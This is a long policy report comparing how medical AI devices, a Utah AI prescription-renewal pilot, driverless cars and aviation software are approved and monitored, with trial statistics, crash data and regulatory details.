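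The clinical data came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The researchers treated these grades as the correct answers and compared the system's results with them for 819 patients.

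| | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the software caught, was 173/198, or 87.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 92%. Specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly cleared, was 556/621, or 89.5%, with an interval of about 87% to 92%. (The article's main figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, adjust for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients.)

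The trial's endpoints were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Both estimates exceeded these thresholds, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 82%, so the device's true sensitivity could be below 85%. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that it was above 85% would have needed a larger trial or a better result.

The results also depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. About 24% of the trial's patients had the disease, and 73% of the software's referrals were correct. In a clinic where 10% have it, the same software would refer about 87 diseased patients and 94 healthy ones of every 1,000 patients tested, so more than half of its referrals would be false alarms.

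The label includes these limits as warnings against using IDx-DR on patients who are pregnant, have had laser treatment or surgery on the eye, or have symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

After release, the maker must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days. Obvious failures are more likely to be reported than subtle ones. If the software misses a patient's retinopathy, the damage may not show for years, and the patient's next doctor may not connect it with the earlier test. The reports also don't include the number of patients screened, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

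### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, and critics say it clears many of them on weak evidence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices. The summaries for 126 of them described only retrospective studies, which run the software on old records. None of the 54 devices they rated high-risk had a prospective study. Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices.

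Differences can also accumulate over a chain of clearances, so that each device closely resembles its predicate but the latest differs greatly from the first. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these chains in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* and found that more than a third of the AI devices descended from products without AI.

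Defenders of the 510(k) route can point out that makers give the FDA data they never publish, so a device with few publications may still have evidence behind it. A 510(k) can also require a trial. EyeArt, a competitor of IDx-DR, was cleared in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate, but the special controls required clinical data, and its maker ran its own multicentre trial. A retrospective study can also be a fair test of software that reads stored scans, because a scan doesn't change with age.

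That last point applies only to reading the images. Old images can't show whether a newly trained nurse will take a usable photograph, or whether a radiologist will stop looking carefully once the software has marked a scan as normal. The point doesn't apply to chatbots at all, because what a patient types next depends on the chatbot's last answer, and testers therefore can't replay an old conversation with new software. This gives the critics a stronger case against clearing generative AI by similarity than against most such clearances for image analysis so far.

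### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. AI developers want to retrain their models often, and a predetermined change control plan lets them do so within limits. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new submission. The first such plans date from 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

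A plan has three parts. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system wants to support a second camera. The description of modifications would name the camera. The modification protocol would set out the test in advance, for example photographing 400 patients with both cameras and releasing the update under the plan only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity stays above 80%. The impact assessment would explain what could go wrong, such as more blurred images from older patients, and how the maker would deal with it. A plan can't cover a new intended use, such as detecting glaucoma.

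To guard against drift between products, the law also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under its plan.

This is the most developed form of change control for AI, and it would suit the refund agent if its owner could foresee the changes. It suits a device built on another company's language model less well, because the device maker can't describe in advance what the model's developer will change and may not learn of a change unless the contract requires notice. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that performance can also drift when nobody has changed anything. The FDA's quality rules, however, generally require new verification only after a design change.

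### Generative AI

None of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by about September 2026 used generative AI. A few generative AI products had "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't give permission to sell. Others had joined a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

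On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA stresses on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI* article. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

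The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is how autonomous the software is, from only informing, to recommending an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat and software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke might be equally autonomous, but a mistake by the stroke software could kill within hours. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how these scales map onto the three existing device classes or how much evidence each level would require.

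For premarket review, the FDA is considering an assessment of competence, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes as loosely modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. The maker would first run benchmarks for clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Lenz lists the options:

- running the device on past patients' data
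- "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside normal care without affecting it
- conversations with people who play patients from a script
- having clinicians judge its outputs
- a prospective study

The device maker would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, which device makers could cite with permission.

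The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. There are too many possible conversations to test, so some trade of this kind is probably unavoidable. It makes sense where mistakes are mild and reviewers can find them quickly, but not for the stroke software, where monitoring would mostly record deaths after they happened. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

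### Software outside device law

A product counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude therefore remain outside the FDA's remit, even though people use them for medical advice. In research cited by MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of language model users had turned to one for mental health. The same model could be a regulated device in one company's diagnostic app and an unregulated product in its developer's own chatbot, because the companies make different claims about it.

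Congress also exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional check the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the advice itself. IDx-DR would fail the first condition, and an app that advises patients directly would fail the third.

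Wellness products are another gap, because the FDA generally does not regulate software that encourages healthy habits without claiming to treat a disease. The agency recently loosened this exemption. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom added generative AI to give users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025 called for a clearer distinction between wellness products and devices.

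Software that regulators have not reviewed can perform far worse than its buyers expect. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted health records company Epic's sepsis warning system, which the FDA had not authorised. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the system on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

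### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has waived state law to let generative AI do a medical job. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from Doctronic to renew a prescription. The chatbot confirms who they are, asks about their medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

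The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for listed drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The AI can't start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled substances. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time. Doctronic must report monthly how often its doctors agree with the AI.

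Human review loosens in three phases. According to Healthesystems, the first covers 250 patients, and a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy (other accounts apply the figure to each class of drug). For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after it is made. After that, reviews are monthly. Even a perfect record on 250 patients would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%.

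TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises results from the first five months as percentages. The equivalent numbers per 1,000 requests are as follows.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information, such as lab results) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overcautious) |

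The 65 cases matter most because, in a later phase, those patients would receive the drug before any doctor reviewed their case. Reviews in the second phase still measure mistakes but happen too late to prevent them.

The 91% agreement on renewals is also well below what the state had claimed earlier. Utah's commerce department had said that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's application to the state had cited 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, but that was in 500 urgent-care consultations, which turned out to be a poor guide to the different task of renewing prescriptions.

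A disagreement isn't necessarily an error by the AI. According to State of Utah slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing no more than minor-to-moderate risk. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the reviewer might not have known. Outside testers also found weaknesses when they attacked the system, although the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

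In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had not been consulted, and they warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic's founders replied that patients already go without medicine because they can't get timely renewals, and that the company would earn its autonomy by proving itself (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). Both risks are real, but the state can't yet compare them. By the three-month update, it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

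The state kept the pilot running but removed one drug from the list, strengthened the requirements on health records and commissioned an independent evaluation. In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants common standards for when a system is ready to practise, comparable to the years of testing and training that doctors go through. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe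 drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

The comparison with doctors is more useful for supervised practice than for exams. An examiner can test a doctor on a sample of topics and infer a good deal about the rest, but a language model's success at one task is weaker evidence of how it will do at the next. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.5 was far more consistent at airline service than at general research. Supervised practice instead produces evidence about the actual job. Software can also work through thousands of supervised cases much faster than a trainee.

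A licence for software would also need limits that a doctor's doesn't. Medical licences are broad and rely on doctors to recognise what they aren't competent to do, but current models are bad at spotting their own failures. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, and the new version can repeat a new mistake with every patient. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. A workable licence would therefore cover one version of a system for a stated set of tasks, much like FDA authorisation but with a longer period of supervised use.

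It isn't clear who would issue one. In the US, states license doctors and the federal government regulates devices. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which would put it under state regulation. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the system now falls under the FDA's authority. Others question how far that authority extends over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

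RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves. These systems would be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. A hospital that builds its own software can test it on its own patients and track their outcomes, which a company selling to hundreds of hospitals usually can't do.

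## How driverless vehicles are approved

A driverless car, like a medical device, is approved for a stated use. Engineers call this use the operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the car may drive itself.

### The operational design domain

The first international rules for self-driving cars kept this domain very narrow. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. According to MarkLines, drivers could use these systems only on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic, and at first only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Such roads also have no junctions, so engineers have far fewer situations to test.

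The California Department of Motor Vehicles enforces the state's rules for commercial driverless service, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer must define the car's domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. It must also list common conditions in which the car can't drive reliably, such as bad weather, and explain how the car responds to them, for example by pulling out of traffic and stopping. Finally, it must certify that the car can't drive itself outside the domain. A passenger therefore can't override the limits on a robotaxi's use the way a doctor can ignore the label on a medical device.

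Seven kinds of change need fresh approval:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

For most driverless cars, California requires the maker to drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case before making a listed change to the domain where the car operates. New driving software isn't on the list, so the state controls it less tightly, although it could change how the car behaves everywhere.

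### Three approval regimes

| | California | UK | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in | Act passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 | Expected to take effect in January 2027 |
| Who decides | The DMV | The Secretary of State for Transport | A national approval authority |
| Standard | No unreasonable risk | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
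| Main evidence | Test miles, incident records and a safety case | Proof that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | An audited safety management system, a safety case and tests |
| How approval ends | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit | The Secretary of State varies, suspends or withdraws the authorisation | The authority that granted approval withdraws it |

California grants companies permits for driverless vehicles in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one, for at least 50,000 miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Companies applying to offer commercial service must also report the previous year's collisions, hard braking and, for fully driverless cars, times a car got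 stuck.

The DMV must approve a complete application if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". As Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes, the regulations don't define that phrase, so the DMV has wide discretion. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

The US government doesn't license driverless cars before they go into service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes, investigates possible defects and can order recalls.

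The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances that the authorisation specifies. If the company breaks its obligations, the government can order it to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

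A UN vehicle forum adopted rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety and show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also monitor the car's performance once it is on the road. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation, which takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

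Countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement, including EU members and Japan, will then recognise one another's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a car from one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. Makers avoid repeating the process dozens of times, but they can also apply to whichever authority they expect to be easiest to satisfy. If another country finds that a car doesn't conform, it must notify the authority that approved the car. In the meantime, it can ban the car from its own roads if it considers the car dangerous.

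The US, China and Canada adopted the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives a reason. The EU can already approve fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

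### Which human driver

A comparison with human drivers gives regulators a standard that the public can understand, but regulators have to choose what kind of driver to compare against. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UK and the UN both chose a more demanding standard, a careful and competent driver.

Under the UN rules, each maker decides how to turn that phrase into a test. A draft of the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for makers to explain how they apply the concept and does not presume that any one approach is best. The UK's proposal for the same passage, in another GlobalAutoRegs entry titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), mentions some approaches based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour.

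A reference driver is a mathematical model of how a good driver reacts. Regulation 157 uses such models for three kinds of motorway event. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that they separate the crashes a car must avoid from those that no driver could reasonably prevent. Suppose the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to start braking and then slows by 7.5 metres per second every second. At 60 km/h, this driver travels 20 metres before braking and 18.5 metres while braking, so stopping takes 38.5 metres. A car therefore fails the test if it hits an obstacle that appears 50 metres ahead, but not if the obstacle appears 30 metres ahead.

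A test like this gives a clear result for the events it covers, but city driving involves many more kinds of event, including some that depend on guessing what another person intends. This may be why the new UN rules avoid "a single, bright-line performance metric", as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts it. The approving authority has to judge both whether the maker chose a fair human comparison and whether the car outperformed it.

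### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Applying the formula for failure-free trials, with each mile as a trial and 95% confidence, gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

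A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance without a death. Measuring the death rate takes much longer. With *k* deaths, the relative margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*k*, so an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

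Both figures assume that the cars don't change, but any company would update its software within 12 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before the public started using them.

California's 50,000-mile minimum provides little evidence even about injuries. In the areas where Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, compares itself with human drivers, those drivers have an injury crash about once every 255,000 miles. A car with five times that rate would still have a 37% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The requirement does keep out cars that can barely drive, and the records of hard braking and stuck vehicles give the DMV more evidence than crashes alone.

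### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now has far more evidence about its cars than any test fleet could have produced. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's June 2026 figures, which cover more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas through March. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

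The first three rows of the table use those figures and the numbers of avoided crashes from *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). The rows for particular road users come from Waymo's data hub as it stood in September. Dividing the number of avoided crashes by the percentage reduction gives the number of crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting the avoided crashes from that number gives Waymo's total. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's total but treat the human figure as exact.

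| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 82 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 57 | 9 | 84% | 70–93% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66–94% |

In an earlier study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers sorted crashes from the first 56.7 million miles into 11 types. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers, and the study's 95% interval is 87% to 99%. The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse.

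The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety is among the critics of these comparisons, The Verge Today reports. One of its objections is that robotaxis sometimes travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and that empty trips alone are unlikely to explain such a large reduction. The reductions for pedestrians and cyclists support that reply, since neither group rides in the car.

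The group also points out that Waymo's total driving is about 0.004% of the distance Americans drove in 2023. That share is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, which depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo had 155 injury crashes where 862 would be expected of human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance.

A better objection is that Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, while people don't always report crashes with minor injuries to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upwards, using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Serious crashes are much more likely to be reported, so this problem affects the 94% figure less.

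The benchmark also describes average drivers, while the UK and UN rules refer to careful and competent ones. In 2022 Waymo published a comparison with a model of a sober, always attentive driver, using simulations of real fatal crashes. When another driver had started the conflict, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Waymo would therefore have crashed two-thirds as often as the attentive driver, a much smaller advantage than it has over average drivers.

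Waymo's record is weakest as evidence about deaths. At more than 4 million miles a week, its total should have passed the 275 million miles required by Kalra and Paddock's test in about July 2026, but that figure assumes no deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo wasn't at fault, but the human death rate also includes such crashes. The test would take about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Its human benchmark is for surface streets, so the comparison offers little evidence about motorways.

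### What a safety case adds

Regulators can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before the first commercial trip, so California and the UN both require a safety case, in which the maker sets out its claims about the car, the argument for each claim and the evidence behind it. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians who step into the road at night. The maker could argue that the sensors detect people in the dark, that the car brakes in time and that it still stops if one sensor fails. The evidence might include track tests with dummies, thousands of simulated encounters and proof that the simulator's results match those from the track.

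This structure lets an assessor look for a missing step. If all the track tests were on dry roads, they don't support a claim about rain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the UN rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators will audit whether the maker's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee.

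California's safety case must cover hardware and software failures, the car's behaviour when nothing has broken, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. Previously, US makers could send NHTSA voluntary self-assessments, which the agency did not approve or comment on. Covington describes these as mostly high-level narratives. California's DMV will review the safety cases in detail and may bring in outside experts.

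The weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking approval writes it. If the company overlooks a hazard, the safety case will omit it, and an assessor who sees only the company's evidence may miss it too. Driving on public roads will eventually expose some of these gaps, so a regulator also needs to be able to act after approval.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had permission in 2023 to run robotaxis in San Francisco. In August, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

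On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service with immediate effect. It said the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise did not at first disclose that the car moved again after stopping. Cruise then halted driverless service across the US and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a collision. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

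Mileage statistics would not have predicted this failure. The software pulled over, which is usually sensible after a crash, but it had misclassified the type of crash. The regulator also depended on the company for the facts. California still treats misrepresentation as grounds for immediate suspension, which is reasonable because a permit based on a company's evidence means little if the company conceals some of it.

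The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company without fully suspending it. The DMV can limit the company's fleet size and the areas, hours or weather in which its cars operate, or require a person in the car again. A company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime. The company can resume once it satisfies the DMV that it has dealt with the problem.

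### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times that school year, including several times after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct their software through an update. It kept its service running and reported no injuries.

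The case shows why regulators need to monitor more than crashes. A car could pass hundreds of stopped buses before a child stepped out in front of it, so a car with a low injury rate can still be driving dangerously. Regulators also have to check repairs, because the first update failed to fix the problem. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, which would help in such a case. The company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV could already immediately suspend any vehicles subject to an open federal recall that concerns their driving software.

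### What driving has that general AI lacks

Driving suits a reliability gate unusually well because the task is bounded. A car has a small set of possible actions, and its maker can restrict it to certain streets. A general-purpose assistant, by contrast, may write a contract for one user and plan a chemistry lesson for the next, so nobody can list its conditions of use the way a robotaxi company lists its streets.

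Companies can also count miles, and they know which car drove them. An AI agent's work could be measured in hours or calls to software tools, but a mile is more uniform than a task, which might mean renaming a file or rewriting a payroll system. Pan and colleagues found that no public record yet pairs agents' failures with a count of their work. Failures are also easier to see on the road. A crash leaves damage and usually a witness, whereas the reader of a wrong legal summary may never learn that it is wrong.

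Finally, decades of police and insurance records show how often human drivers crash. Few organisations know how often their own staff make mistakes in ordinary office work, so most have no human error rate to compare an AI system's with.

Narrow AI systems can still share many of driving's features. The refund agent has a single job and a countable number of cases, and its owner could learn the clerks' error rate by having a sample of their old decisions rechecked. A general-purpose model has none of these features until somebody gives it a particular job. It can also reach millions of users on the day of its release. A robotaxi company has to build its fleet car by car and open one city at a time, which gives a regulator time to notice a problem and stop the expansion.

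## Approval by process in aviation, banking and the EU's high-risk rules

A robotaxi company can count crashes, but aviation regulators allow the worst failures of flight-control software only about once in a billion flight-hours, and no test programme could run long enough to check that rate. Regulators therefore look at how the aircraft maker developed the software. Bank supervisors and the EU's rules for high-risk AI also rely on evidence about process, though they require much less of it.

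### Severity classes in aviation

The maker of an airliner has to list the ways each system could fail and rate how badly each failure would affect the people aboard. The worse the effect, the less often the failure may happen. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the limits in the second column below. The last three columns show what DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, requires of software that could cause such a failure.

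| Worst effect | Allowed rate per flight-hour | Software level | Objectives | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition within each decision |
| Hazardous: death or serious injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every decision |
| Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
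| Minor: a slight reduction in safety margins | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No set share of the code |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | Nothing |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation in the guidance. Airliners had historically suffered a serious accident about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

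10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

For hardware, engineers can work towards this limit by combining the failure rates of components. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Regulators also reject any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program fail on the same input. DO-178C therefore doesn't attach a failure rate to any of its levels. A Level A program has been through the strictest development process, but its maker can't list it in the safety assessment as failing once in a billion hours.

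### What DO-178C requires

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and record-keeping. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. At Level A, someone other than the developer must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

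Tests have to exercise the code more thoroughly as the possible harm increases. Suppose a program opens the spoilers on an aircraft's wings if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. At Level C, one test in which the spoilers open is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B also needs a test in which they stay shut. At Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four:

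- armed, wheels spinning, gear not compressed: the spoilers open
- the same, but not armed: they stay shut
- armed, wheels not spinning, gear not compressed: they stay shut
- armed, wheels not spinning, gear compressed: they open

### Why learned software fits badly

A neural network can satisfy the coverage rules very easily because its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. A single image can run nearly every line of a program that detects runways. But the program's behaviour depends on millions of learned weights, and reviewers cannot trace any individual weight to a requirement.

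EASA (2026) makes the same point in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Developers of conventional software break a high-level requirement into smaller ones until each is simple enough to code. EASA warns that these smaller requirements may not fully describe how a system that learns from data behaves, and that its performance also depends heavily on its training data and may be sensitive to changes in its surroundings.

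EASA proposes extending the process to the data. An applicant would have to show how it selected and labelled the data, why the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and how well the trained model handles new cases and disturbances. It would also have to link these results to the aircraft's safety assessment and monitor the system in service. EASA wants the amount of evidence to rise with the risk and with how far people rely on the system. A tool might need no qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but it would need qualification if engineers used that output unchecked in safety-related work.

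Most of this is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's list of recent work for a September 2026 conference didn't include the second proposal.

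In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published draft technical guidance that covers "advanced automation", including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Earlier guidance covered only systems that assist people or act under their oversight. The draft adds reinforcement learning as well. Comments closed on August 12.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Evidence about a learned system describes the version that flies, but a learning system could change after the regulator has approved it. The roadmap favours working within existing aviation rules and introducing AI gradually, starting where failures would do little harm.

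### Safety integrity levels in industry

Factories, chemical plants and railways use a related scheme. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a device that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. The 2010 edition of its first part defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) on each of two scales, one for functions needed no more than once a year and one for functions needed more often or continuously.

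| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
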